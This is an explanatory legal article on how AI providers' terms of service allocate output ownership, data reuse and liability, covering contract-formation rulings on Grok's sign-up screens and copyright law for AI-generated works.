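# Terms of service as AI governance: who owns outputs, who may reuse data and who pays for harm

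## How AI terms of service work and what the surveys of them cover

Terms of service are the standard contracts under which companies offer online products to the public. Companies that sell or give away access to AI models ("providers") write them too, and anyone who uses a commercial chatbot is subject to one. Between provider and user, these contracts settle several questions that legislatures and courts have left open, including who owns what a model produces, whether the provider may train its next model on a customer's data, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

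When a novelist opens a free ChatGPT account and pastes in a draft chapter for rewriting, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) treat her use of the service as agreement to the contract, though a court might not hold her to it. As between her and OpenAI, she owns both the chapter (the "input") and the rewritten version (the "output"). OpenAI may use both to improve its services, and she has to opt out if she does not want them used to train its models. OpenAI gives no warranty that the output is free of somebody else's copyrighted text. She must bring any claim against the company alone and before a private arbitrator, unless it fits in small claims court or she opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. On a free account, the terms cap OpenAI's liability to her at $100.

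### The stack of documents

A user who accepts OpenAI's terms accepts more than one document, and the word "terms" covers all of them. The Terms of Use incorporate the Service Terms and require the user to comply with several other documents, including the Usage Policies. OpenAI calls its Privacy Policy important reading but states that it "does not form part of these Terms".

OpenAI's main terms of use took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, still showed the January version on its *OpenAI Terms of Use* page on 21 October. The documents under the main terms have changed since then.

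OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, contain separate rules for individual products and features, and they prevail wherever they conflict with the main contract, the Terms of Use. In the Terms of Use, OpenAI assigns to the user whatever rights it has in the output. A user who read only that contract would miss an exception in the Service Terms, which exclude the spoken replies of ChatGPT's voice feature from the assignment and allow only non-commercial use of them.

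OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list forbidden uses, from real-money gambling to academic dishonesty. Their changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. OpenAI announced the latest revision on 21 October 2026 and put it into effect on 20 November. Among other changes, it expands the Terms of Use's one-line ban on using output to build competing models into several paragraphs. The rules for users therefore changed between January and December, although the main contract kept the same date.

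The contract also depends on where the user lives. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to residents of the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Residents of the EEA and Switzerland contract with an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, rather than the Delaware company that contracts with Americans.

Businesses and developers have a separate contract, the OpenAI Services Agreement. It replaced the earlier Business Terms on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The version in force since January 2026 covers ChatGPT's business editions and the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products, according to ConductAtlas. The agreement includes a data processing addendum, which OpenAI (2025) updated in December 2025. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*,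 the index of all these texts, has 38 entries, though some of them (a tax strategy, a statement on modern slavery) do not affect users' rights.

The line between consumer and business terms is not always firm, even though they are separate documents. If someone signs up for ChatGPT with a work email address, OpenAI may move the account into the employer's business account, and the employer's administrator can then see its contents. Marks & Clerk, a firm of intellectual property attorneys, warns that employees who do company work through personal accounts on unapproved tools may leave their employer with weaker contractual rights if a problem arises.

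Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, divides its customers in much the same way. In August 2025 it began asking individual users whether it could train models on their conversations. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) exempted every service under its Commercial Terms, including access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

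### In what sense the terms govern

Legal scholars use *private ordering* to mean rules that private parties, rather than a legislature or court, set by contract. OpenAI's ban on using its services for political campaigning is an example. AI terms of service are also *adhesion contracts*, standard forms that one side writes and the other can only accept or reject. If a ChatGPT user disagrees with a change to the terms, the only option the terms give is to stop using the service.

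A provider's terms can override some legal rules but not others. A *default rule* applies unless the contract provides otherwise. Under American sales law, for instance, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, but can disclaim that promise. A *mandatory rule* applies regardless of the contract, as with the legal guarantee that consumers in the EEA have for digital services such as ChatGPT.

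Where the law is silent or unsettled, providers use their terms to allocate rights. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) explains how this works for copyright. Lawyers still dispute who should own AI output and who should be liable when it infringes someone's copyright. But owners can transfer copyright, and American courts treat online terms as contracts, so a provider can divide ownership and risk between itself and its users before those disputes are settled. The terms cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise, a limit reflected in OpenAI's wording, which assigns the company's right in output, "if any". They also cannot bind an outsider, such as an artist whose picture the output resembles.

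Providers also use the terms to override default legal rules. OpenAI's two consumer contracts suggest how much this depends on what the law permits. In the American version, the company offers its service "as is", disclaims every warranty it lawfully can, and chooses California law. In the European version, it promises "reasonable skill and care", accepts the user's local courts and applies the law of the user's country. Mandatory consumer law is the most likely reason for the difference. The European contract's addendum for people who use ChatGPT commercially supports this reading, because it restores the American clauses on California law, San Francisco courts and a liability cap of the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

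Enforcement is also largely in the provider's hands. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the terms, that the law requires it, or that the user's activity could cause harm to anyone. In Europe it must reach that view "reasonably and objectively". A user who thinks the company made a mistake can appeal to the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described one enforcement case, in which OpenAI investigated a cluster of ChatGPT accounts promoting a supposed expert institute and then banned them. Under the Usage Policies, the company may also grant chosen partners exceptions case by case.

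Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, judged private ordering to be "probably the most significant current form of governance of foundation models", the large models behind chatbots and similar services. They wrote in 2024, after the EU had passed its AI Act but before most of the work of interpreting and enforcing it, so their judgment may be out of date. They also point out that a provider's rules affect people who never dealt with the provider, because companies that build on a model often have to impose the provider's conditions on their own users.

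### Four surveys of the terms

What a clause provides, whether a court would enforce it, and whether the law should allow it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Surveys of terms mainly address the first. Besides the studies by Newman and Sawicki and by Edwards and colleagues, two surveys date from March 2026. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the contracts as a European consumer would encounter them. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) compares consumer and commercial contracts.

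| Survey | Material | Date | Standpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newman and Sawicki | Terms of 86 web products | Collected January to May 2025 | Users under American law |
| Pandit and colleagues | 21 documents from 6 services | Archived copies of 6 November 2025 | Consumer in the EU |
| Michels and colleagues | 20 contracts from 13 providers | Survey dated March 2026 | Consumers and businesses in the UK and Europe |
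| Edwards and colleagues | Terms of 13 services | As of the end of March 2023 | Users, across several countries' services |

In late 2024, Newman and Sawicki merged the venture capital firm a16z's ranking of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a list from the law firm Jayaram Law of products its clients wanted to track. This gave 101 products, but one shut down before collection began. The remaining 100 are probably the source of the figure of 100 contracts in a summary of the study. Newman and Sawicki then dropped eight products, mostly because public terms were missing or were only part of the contract, and six more (five of them cloud infrastructure) that raised different copyright questions. At least two research assistants read each remaining set of terms and hand-coded it for clauses on copyright and for 16 kinds of clause that affect disputes. Newman and Sawicki reviewed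 the coding and settled any differences.

This is by far the broadest of the four surveys, but its percentages are easy to misread. Each product counts once, so a niche image editor weighs as much as ChatGPT, and a clause that appears in half the contracts may bind far more or far fewer than half of all users. The selection also shapes the headline result that all 86 products came with online terms, because Newman and Sawicki had already removed two products for having no public terms. They also left out mobile apps, where they thought enforceability might differ, and their copy of OpenAI's contract is older than the version now in force.

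Pandit and colleagues studied just six services, in detail: two from big technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the United States (Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek) and two from prominent newer companies (ChatGPT and Claude). They answered a codebook of 59 questions for each service. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, one per service, and the members of each pair coded the terms separately.

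The paired annotators disagreed in 86 cases out of roughly 350 answers, either because only one had recorded something or because they had recorded different things. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then worked through the cases with each pair until they agreed. Copilot accounted for 24 of the discrepancies, DeepSeek for 23 and Le Chat for only two. The way the companies arrange their documents may partly explain the difference. According to *Terms of (Ab)Use*, the AI Accountability Lab's website for the project, Le Chat's terms fill one document and Copilot's fill five. The lab's researchers found one of Copilot's five only through a web search, because none of the other pages they had reached linked to it. But ChatGPT's terms filled seven documents and produced only eight discrepancies, so this can't be the whole explanation.

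Six services are too few to support claims about the whole market. Pandit and colleagues also left out enterprise contracts and counted only documents that a provider expressly makes part of its terms. That rule is sensible for studying contracts, but it excludes OpenAI's privacy policy, where the company explains how it collects and uses personal information.

The survey by Michels and colleagues is the most useful of the four for business contracts. It covers American, European and Chinese providers of chat services, and deals with choice of law and forum, the provider's duties and liability, acceptable use, and termination. Michels and colleagues also partly address enforceability by analysing the clauses in light of English and EU law. As Marks & Clerk note, the survey does not cover terms on intellectual property, data or security, so it does not help with who owns output or who may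 train on data.

Edwards and colleagues began their study in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and present it partly as a record of that early period. They examined the terms of services that generate text, images, audio and video, concentrating on copyright, privacy and dispute resolution. Many of the contracts kept changing while they worked, and they describe their results as qualitative. Although the study is good evidence of how the industry started, it is a poor guide to any provider's current terms.

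Edwards and colleagues also considered studying companies that build products on other firms' models, but they gave up on Harvey AI, the best-known example in legal services, because its terms were a trade secret. Newman and Sawicki excluded four enterprise products because such products typically rely heavily on private documents. None of the four surveys therefore covers the contracts that large customers negotiate in private, where a buyer with bargaining power could get quite different terms.

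## When users are bound by terms they have not read

A large company that negotiates its own contract with an AI provider will normally have a lawyer read it. People who sign up for a chatbot seldom read the terms, but American courts still enforce many of them. Legal scholars have long disagreed about why an unread form should bind anyone and how much of it should.

### Why an unread form might bind

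The traditional rule in American law is the *duty to read*. Courts judge agreement by a person's outward conduct, because the other side cannot see what that person knew or meant. Someone who signs a contract without reading it therefore agrees to the whole text, unless the other side committed fraud or a similar wrong. The "duty" means only that the signer takes the risk of what the text contains; nobody can sue her for not reading it. Under this rule, the novelist with the free ChatGPT account accepts everything in the contract, including the $100 liability cap, as long as OpenAI gave her a fair chance to see it. The rule makes contracts predictable, but it treats not reading as carelessness. For most users, not reading is sensible, because reading takes time and they cannot change clauses they dislike.

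Karl Llewellyn, the chief architect of America's Uniform Commercial Code, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a customer specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties discussed and to the general type of deal. The customer gives "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, which covers any term that is not unreasonable or indecent and does not undercut what the parties discussed. Chatbot users don't discuss terms with the provider, so the nearest equivalent is the price and the advertised description of the plan. A ban on using the chatbot for fraud would easily fall within blanket assent, while a clause letting the provider publish a subscriber's private conversations probably would not. The account is less helpful for terms between these extremes, since lawyers could argue either way about whether a $100 liability cap is reasonable for a free service.

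In *Contracts of Adhesion: An Essay in Reconstruction* (1983), Todd Rakoff argued for reversing the presumption. He separated the "visible" terms of a standard form, which enough customers bargain or shop over, from the "invisible" ones, which they do not. He proposed that courts presume invisible terms unenforceable and apply the ordinary law instead, unless the company can justify departing from it. A clause made easier to see would still be invisible if customers ignored it when choosing a product. A chatbot's monthly price is clearly visible in Rakoff's sense, its policy on training with users' conversations may have become visible, and a clause sending all lawsuits to Texas is almost certainly invisible.

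Friedrich Kessler's *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943) focuses more on the seller's bargaining power than on whether the customer knows the terms. Kessler accepted that standard forms save money and that customers may share in the savings. But a customer who needs a product may be unable to get better terms, because the seller has a monopoly or its competitors all use the same clauses. The seller's form then works as private legislation, and whether the customer read it hardly matters. Similarly, a chatbot user who read all the terms would be no better able to negotiate them.

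The AI market fits Kessler's description only in part. Of the 86 contracts that Newman and Sawicki surveyed, 91.9% specify which law applies, and only two specify the law of the user's home. But only about half require arbitration, so a user who cared enough could find a product without it, though it might not be the product they wanted.

American courts mostly start from the duty to read and add a notice requirement. They have adopted part of Llewellyn's limit, for example by excluding terms that the drafter had reason to know the customer would reject. They have not adopted Rakoff's presumption, and they judge a term's fairness mainly through separate doctrines that apply once an agreement exists.

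### What courts look for on the screen

Most of the law on online agreement is state contract law, which federal courts apply when a case comes before them. The chatbot rulings so far lean heavily on California law as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has interpreted it. A user who actually knew about the terms cannot complain about how the website displayed them. For everyone else, according to PPC Land, a news site on digital marketing, the provider has to show two things:

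1. The website gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms.
2. The user then did something that "unambiguously manifests" agreement to them.

When judges decide whether a notice of terms was conspicuous, they consider the type of transaction, because someone opening an account for repeated use should expect terms more than someone making a single purchase. They also consider the notice's size, colour and position, and whether its links are recognisable as links.

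Lawyers classify online terms by what the user has to do to accept them. A *clickwrap* requires the user to tick a box or press a button that expressly accepts the terms. A *scrollwrap* also makes the user scroll through the text. Courts routinely enforce both, and Newman and Sawicki quote a 2006 article by the legal scholar Mark Lemley reporting that every court to consider clickwraps had found them enforceable. A *browsewrap* links to the terms on the page and treats use of the site as agreement, which courts generally reject if the user did not know about the terms. A *sign-in wrap* falls between clickwrap and browsewrap. It tells users that they accept the terms by signing up, but does not require them to acknowledge this in a separate step.

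Even a clickwrap does not show that anyone read the contract. *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, describes a 2026 case about a rent-payment website where tenants had to tick a box before paying but never had to open the linked terms. Courts accept the tick because it shows that the user knew terms existed and chose to go ahead.

### Skaggs, Rose and Chen

Three rulings between August and October 2026 show how much can depend on the design of a page. All involve Elon Musk's companies: xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X. (Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, so the same business appears in court papers under several names.)

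Austin Skaggs, a California resident, sued xAI in May 2026 on behalf of all Americans who had typed queries into Grok's website, alleging that the company disclosed private information to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. Skaggs argued that he had never received notice of the Texas clause, rather than that it was unfair. On 13 August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed that he had not received notice.

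The sign-up page had a black background and a large white heading, "Create your account". Below the heading were four buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google, followed by the line "Already have an account? Sign in." At the bottom of the page, below an empty space, a line of grey text stated that users accepted xAI's terms and its privacy policy "by continuing". The links to the two documents were white and underlined.

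Freeman thought Skaggs should have expected some terms, because he had opened an account although Grok did not require one, and had repeatedly used it for sensitive questions about his health and finances. But Freeman faulted the way the notice was presented. A new user who has picked one of the four buttons has no reason to look at the others. Even someone who chose the lowest button would next see a line meant for people who already had accounts, and would probably stop there. Freeman also found the colours unhelpful, since the white links barely stood out from the light grey text and the heading was white too, though it was not a link. Google's logo, the only colourful item on the page, drew attention away from the notice.

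xAI had a second argument, that Skaggs agreed again every time he sent Grok a message. The chat page did carry the words "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". Skaggs called this a browsewrap. Freeman classed it as a sign-in wrap, because a visitor who sent no message would not have agreed to anything, but found that it failed as well. The box for typing was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with links that were not even underlined. xAI's claim that the notice sat directly beneath the box was, Freeman wrote, "patently untrue".

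Devin Rose's case involved the same sign-up page but a different clause. Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 in July for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), he alleges that the subscription renewed without clear warning, that he could not cancel it, and that xAI charged him for three more months. xAI sought to send the dispute to arbitration based on the March sign-up. The terms let users opt out of arbitration by email within 30 days of opening an account, but someone who never saw the clause is unlikely to use that option.

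On 22 October, Judge Noël Wise refused to order arbitration and adopted Freeman's analysis of the page. Rose had pressed the email button, the second of four, and then had "no reason to continue reading". xAI pointed out that its page was uncluttered. Wise accepted that an uncluttered page can help a reader notice muted text, but noted that in the Ninth Circuit cases xAI cited, users also had to acknowledge the terms expressly.

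Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law at Santa Clara University, thinks those precedents are less decisive than Wise suggested (*Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, 2026). He also sees a possible flaw that Wise did not discuss. The notice referred to "continuing", while the buttons said "sign up", and the Ninth Circuit has objected to similar mismatches. The mismatch bears on the second part of the test, whether pressing the button clearly showed agreement.

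In *Chen v. X Corp.*, decided on 15 October, a court in New York enforced the company's terms of service. Chen had sued in New York after losing an account on the social network, and X Corp. asked to move the case to Texas. When Chen signed up, a blue, underlined link to the terms appeared near the "Create My Account" button, and the page stated that creating an account meant agreeing to them. In October 2024 Chen also clicked "Got It" on a pop-up announcing updated terms, which contained the clause sending disputes to Texas. The court found that the sign-up page and the pop-up were enough to bind Chen to the terms.

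The better screen explains part of the difference, but Chen also had no lawyer and did not dispute the link or the click. Goldman doubts that the pop-up would survive a well-argued challenge, because its wording was soft and it did not say that clicking "Got It" meant agreeing. The facts were also more favourable to Musk's companies in several of their earlier victories. PPC Land reports that Freeman distinguished five of them, including two in which the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms and one in which blue links stood between the buttons.

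All three rulings come from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them. They also do not settle whether the terms of ChatGPT or Claude bind anyone. Freeman quoted the Ninth Circuit's warning that it offers no "checklist for website designers" and that small differences in design can decide a case. A provider that relies on a sign-in wrap therefore cannot be sure in advance whether it has a contract. The test also does not establish what users know, and neither judge had to decide whether Skaggs or Rose would have read the terms if the links had been blue.

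### Asking Grok to take an image down

The test is harder to apply when a person contacts a chatbot only to object to what it has done. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York in early 2026 over explicit images of her that she said Grok had generated. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, which makes Grok, almost immediately sued her, accusing her of breaking terms that require disputes to be brought in Texas. It argued in part that she had accepted those terms by asking Grok to remove the images.

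The wording of the contract gives this argument some support. The April version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) provides that "By using our Service, you acknowledge and agree to these Terms." Taken literally, a message asking Grok to stop is a use of Grok. But the wording cannot settle the matter on its own, because a clause defining acceptance does not bind someone who has not yet accepted the contract. The court still has to find adequate notice and conduct that clearly shows agreement. A request to take down a sexual image seems weak evidence of agreement to the terms, especially if asking the chatbot is the quickest way to get the image removed.

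The theories of the unread form also lead to different results here. A strict duty to read might bind her if the notice was prominent enough. Under Llewellyn's account, the "deal" would be a request for removal, and a promise to litigate in Texas over the same images hardly seems a reasonable part of it. Rakoff would presume the Texas clause unenforceable in any event. Kessler's concern about private legislation seems most apt in this case, since under xAI's theory a person would have to submit to the company's rules to ask it to stop hurting her.

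St. Clair's suit did not depend on that theory alone. She had an account on X and, according to PPC Land, conceded that she had seen the terms. A federal court in New York enforced the Texas clause against her in June 2026. *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in July a judge declined to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, finding that she had not shown she was likely to succeed. Her concession puts her in a much weaker position than Skaggs, so the New York rulings are poor evidence that a removal request alone creates a contract.

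St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss the company's parallel countersuit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says* (Curley, 2026). The court issued an order in that case on 20 October 2026, which is worth reading before relying on the removal-request argument.

A week later the company revised Grok's consumer terms, which are now in the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover "your or others' access, interactions and/or use" and purport to form an agreement with anyone who accesses or interacts with the platform. This broader wording would fit St. Clair's request better than "using" did, but it would still not cover someone who never accessed or interacted with the platform. In a separate California lawsuit against xAI, one plaintiff, identified as South Carolina Roe, alleges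 that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. She is not alleged to be an X user, and her father's acceptance of the terms would not ordinarily bind her.

### A child who signs up

In most American states, a person under 18 can make a contract but can also cancel it, either before reaching adulthood or within a reasonable time afterwards. The adult party does not have the same right. Lawyers call such a contract *voidable*, whereas a *void* contract never had legal effect. A 15-year-old who accepts terms of service can therefore cancel the contract even after reading every word, and no sign-up screen can prevent this.

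OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. This may mean fewer children sign up without a parent knowing. But a child's statement that a parent agrees is not the parent's agreement, so a company that wants to bind the parent would need some act by the parent.

According to Bot Mutiny, a parent filed a proposed class action for two children in Hawaii on 13 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. If the terms are merely voidable, the children have to cancel them and their conduct could count against them, whereas a void contract requires no cancellation.

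An earlier case suggests that the stronger claim will be difficult. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument that Facebook's terms were void for minors under California law. It also treated the children's continued use of Facebook after they sued as a sign that they did not want to cancel the terms. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it concerned advertising on a social network. Even so, a child who keeps using a chatbot may find it harder to get out of its terms.

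A minor who cancels a contract generally has to cancel all of it, so a teenager who cancels to avoid an arbitration clause would also give up the provider's promises, including any transfer of rights in the output.

### Terms that change after sign-up

Even a user who reads the terms at sign-up cannot be sure what they will contain a year later. Newman and Sawicki found that 83 of their 86 contracts (96.5%) allow one party to change the terms without the other's prior agreement. Of these, 76 expressly give this power to the provider alone. Forty-seven of the 86 contracts require no meaningful notice of a change. The terms of the video generator Vidnoz, for instance, allow updates "without prior notice", and some other providers promise only to change the date at the top of the page. Because users almost never open the terms when they sign up, they are very unlikely to go back and check the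 date.

Most American courts enforce clauses that let a provider change its terms, according to Newman and Sawicki, especially if the provider accepts even a small obligation to tell users about changes. The main objection is that a provider that can withdraw its promise whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Contract law calls such a promise *illusory*, and it cannot support an agreement because each side has to give something in exchange.

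*Trimble v. Entrata*, the case about the rent-payment website, was decided on this point. Nobody disputed that the tenants had ticked the box. But the terms bound each user to whatever version was in force on the day of the visit, and the company did not have to notify users before or after a change. A tenant could see the new terms only by visiting the site, and the contract treated that visit as acceptance. In August 2026 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, held that the promise to arbitrate was illusory under Maryland law, with one judge dissenting.

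Some AI providers' clauses, including Vidnoz's, look vulnerable to the same argument, at least where Maryland law applies. But the 47 contracts without meaningful notice may still be enforceable, because states differ on the rule. *Trimble* also concerned the arbitration agreement, so other clauses in such a contract may survive even if that agreement fails.

A change to the terms can also fail because a particular user never agreed to it, even if the original contract was sound. To decide whether the user agreed, judges again look at what notice the user received and how the user acted. X Corp. won one case in 2025 after showing a banner about its new terms for a month, while the press also covered the change. xAI relied on weaker evidence in the California lawsuit over Grok's sexual images. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports xAI's argument that three plaintiffs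 who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on update notices and kept using their accounts, which the terms treat as consent.

The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not said which plaintiff saw which. Some of the revisions came during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future changes. That could help other users with old accounts, because a company cannot easily rely on a power to amend the terms if the original contract did not grant one. It would have to show that the user accepted the new terms, and a click on "Got it" might not be enough. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue". A California federal judge has since declined to pause or transfer what appears to be the same case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused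 Or Transferred*.

Providers can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking existing users to choose again, as Anthropic did when it changed its consumer terms in 2025. The rent-payment company could have done the same each time tenants paid, since they were already ticking a box.

Sign-up screens are just as easy to fix. Based on the *Skaggs* ruling, Rob Freund, a lawyer who advises brands on marketing, suggested moving the notice up the page, making it larger and giving the links a different colour. A compulsory tick-box would have avoided the dispute. Companies resist the extra step because some customers may abandon the sign-up, but Freund says companies that leave it out have to accept the legal risk.

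That risk matters financially to people who used the defective screens. Rose can pursue in court a class action that xAI wanted to turn into a private arbitration, and Skaggs can pursue his in California. The rulings do much less for later users. Neither judge found anything wrong with the Texas clause or the arbitration clause itself, so xAI could add a tick-box, leave the contract unchanged, and have a good chance of enforcing it against new users.

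## Who owns what a model produces

Terms of service bind the provider as well as the user, and one of the provider's most attractive promises concerns ownership. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, the user owns the output "as between you and OpenAI", so far as the law allows, and OpenAI assigns to the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any". OpenAI makes the same promise to business customers in its Services Agreement. This wording doesn't guarantee that nobody else may use what ChatGPT made for a user, though many users probably think it does.

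### OpenAI's ownership clause

The phrase "as between you and OpenAI" limits the promise to those two parties. If OpenAI claimed a user's logo as its own, the user could cite the clause and would probably win. But the clause gives the user no claim against a stranger who copies the logo, or against another ChatGPT user, whose contract is with OpenAI, not with the logo's owner.

Because of the words "if any", OpenAI breaks no promise if the law gives it no copyright to pass on, and the company seems to expect that it will have none. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI told officials that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

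OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output. The assignment does not cover other users' output or material from outside services that reaches the user through features such as browsing. OpenAI could therefore give two customers nearly identical logos and make each the owner of their own version without breaking either contract.

The ownership clause is still worth having because it lets someone selling a book or a business show the buyer that the AI company has no claim to the output. Whether the seller can stop anyone else from using the output depends mostly on copyright law.

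### When copyright protects AI output

American copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this in 2019 by applying to register a picture made by his "Creativity Machine". He named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that a human being must author the work "in the first instance". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. It can still consider the human-author rule in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out.

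*Thaler* settles little for ordinary users, who would call themselves the authors and the model their tool. The Copyright Office addressed their position in a January 2025 report. Copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report's key finding on prompts, that prompts alone do not give users enough control with "current generally available technology".

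The Office illustrated this with a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included what the prompt asked for, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

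Users have a stronger claim to copyright if their own work remains perceptible in the output, or if they arrange or modify the output creatively. A novelist who pastes in a draft chapter keeps her copyright in any of her own prose that survives, though she may have none in passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. The UK Government reports that the US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated part that is more than trivial and describe what the human contributed.

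The report states an agency's view, and a court could disagree with it. Newman and Sawicki think that view may not last. The Office based its conclusion about prompts on current technology, so tools that give users finer control could change that conclusion.

Britain has had a different rule since 1988. Its copyright statute protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Protection lasts 50 years, and the law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. The UK Government thinks this will usually be the person who typed the prompt when the work comes from a general-purpose AI system. A user might therefore own the copyright in a picture in Britain when nobody would own it in the United States.

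But the British rule covers only original works, which courts now define as their author's own intellectual creation, bearing a "personal touch". It is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that test. The government doubts that a court would hold that the rule never applies, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but no case shows how it would work.

In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the rule. It had found little evidence that anyone relied on the rule, and 78% of those who answered the relevant questions online opposed keeping it. Works made with AI assistance would keep their protection if a human supplied the creative expression. Purely AI-generated music and video could keep a narrower protection as recordings and films, so text and images would lose the most protection.

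OpenAI's assignment of its rights, "if any", to the user may have some practical value in Britain while the British rule lasts. A court might decide that the company running the model, rather than the user, made the necessary arrangements. OpenAI would then initially own the copyright, and the assignment would transfer it to the user. OpenAI uses the same "as between you and OpenAI" wording in its European terms, which cover British users.

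### A logo that a rival copies

Suppose a designer in the United States asks ChatGPT for a bakery logo and delivers the first result to her client. A rival bakery copies the logo from the client's shopfront. Another ChatGPT user, who has never seen the shop, receives a very similar logo. The table shows what the designer could claim under her contract and American copyright law, for the logo as generated and for a version she has substantially edited.

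| Claim against | Logo as generated | Logo after substantial editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI cannot claim the logo from her, but owes her no copyright | Same, although the law gives her copyright in her own edits |
| The rival who copied it | No copyright claim | A claim if the rival copied her creative edits |
| The other user | No claim | No claim unless that user copied her edits |

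She could not complain to OpenAI that the logo had no copyright, because OpenAI promised only whatever rights it had. The similarity warning would also defeat a complaint about the other user. Her client does not get exclusive rights either, because she has none to sell. If her contract promised them, she might be in breach.

In *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the Munich District Court rejected a plaintiff's copyright claims to three AI-generated logos. He had generated them for his website, and an acquaintance put them on another site without permission. The two men had argued about copyright in AI output beforehand, and the court suspected that they were litigating partly out of scientific interest, but it decided the case anyway.

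He typed two lines to produce the image of a laptop with a floating law book. For an envelope in front of a columned building, he wrote and tested a prompt of about 1,700 characters, but much of it was general ("modern, minimal") or offered the AI a choice of designs. The court compared it to a written order to a human developer. For a handshake with a bell, he picked one of four suggestions and then asked for a series of changes, such as making the bell "look more artistic". The court thought these requests either corrected errors or left the artistic decisions to the AI. His time, care and paid subscription made no difference, because copyright protects creative choices, not labour.

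The Munich court left room for a person to claim authorship through prompting if their creative elements dominate the result. That test seems a little more generous than the Copyright Office's position, but the plaintiff with the long prompt fell far short of meeting it. The decision comes from a lower court and concerns German law, so it would not bind a judge in the designer's case.

Editing gives her a much better claim against the rival. *Understanding Copyright Aspects of AI-Generated Logos*, a guide from the German law firm MTR Legal, suggests reworking the composition, typography, colours and proportions, or combining several elements into a new design. American law also recognises creative modification, but the copyright would cover only what she added. She could sue if the rival copied her lettering and layout, but probably not if the rival copied only the generated wheat sheaf underneath.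 The other user would still be safe, because copyright forbids copying but allows two people to arrive at similar designs independently.

Trade mark law may help the client more than copyright does. It protects signs that identify a business to its customers, regardless of who or what drew them. But the client would have to register the logo or build up rights by using it, and show that the other bakery's version was likely to confuse customers.

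### What other providers promise

OpenAI's approach is the usual one. In Newman and Sawicki's survey, the terms of 57 of the 86 products (66.3%) give the user ownership of any rights in the output. Another 21 (24.4%) do not address the user's interest, three give the user only a licence, one gives the user nothing, and four distinguish between free and paying customers. Of the 65 products whose terms do address the user's interest, 88% make the user the owner whether or not the user pays.

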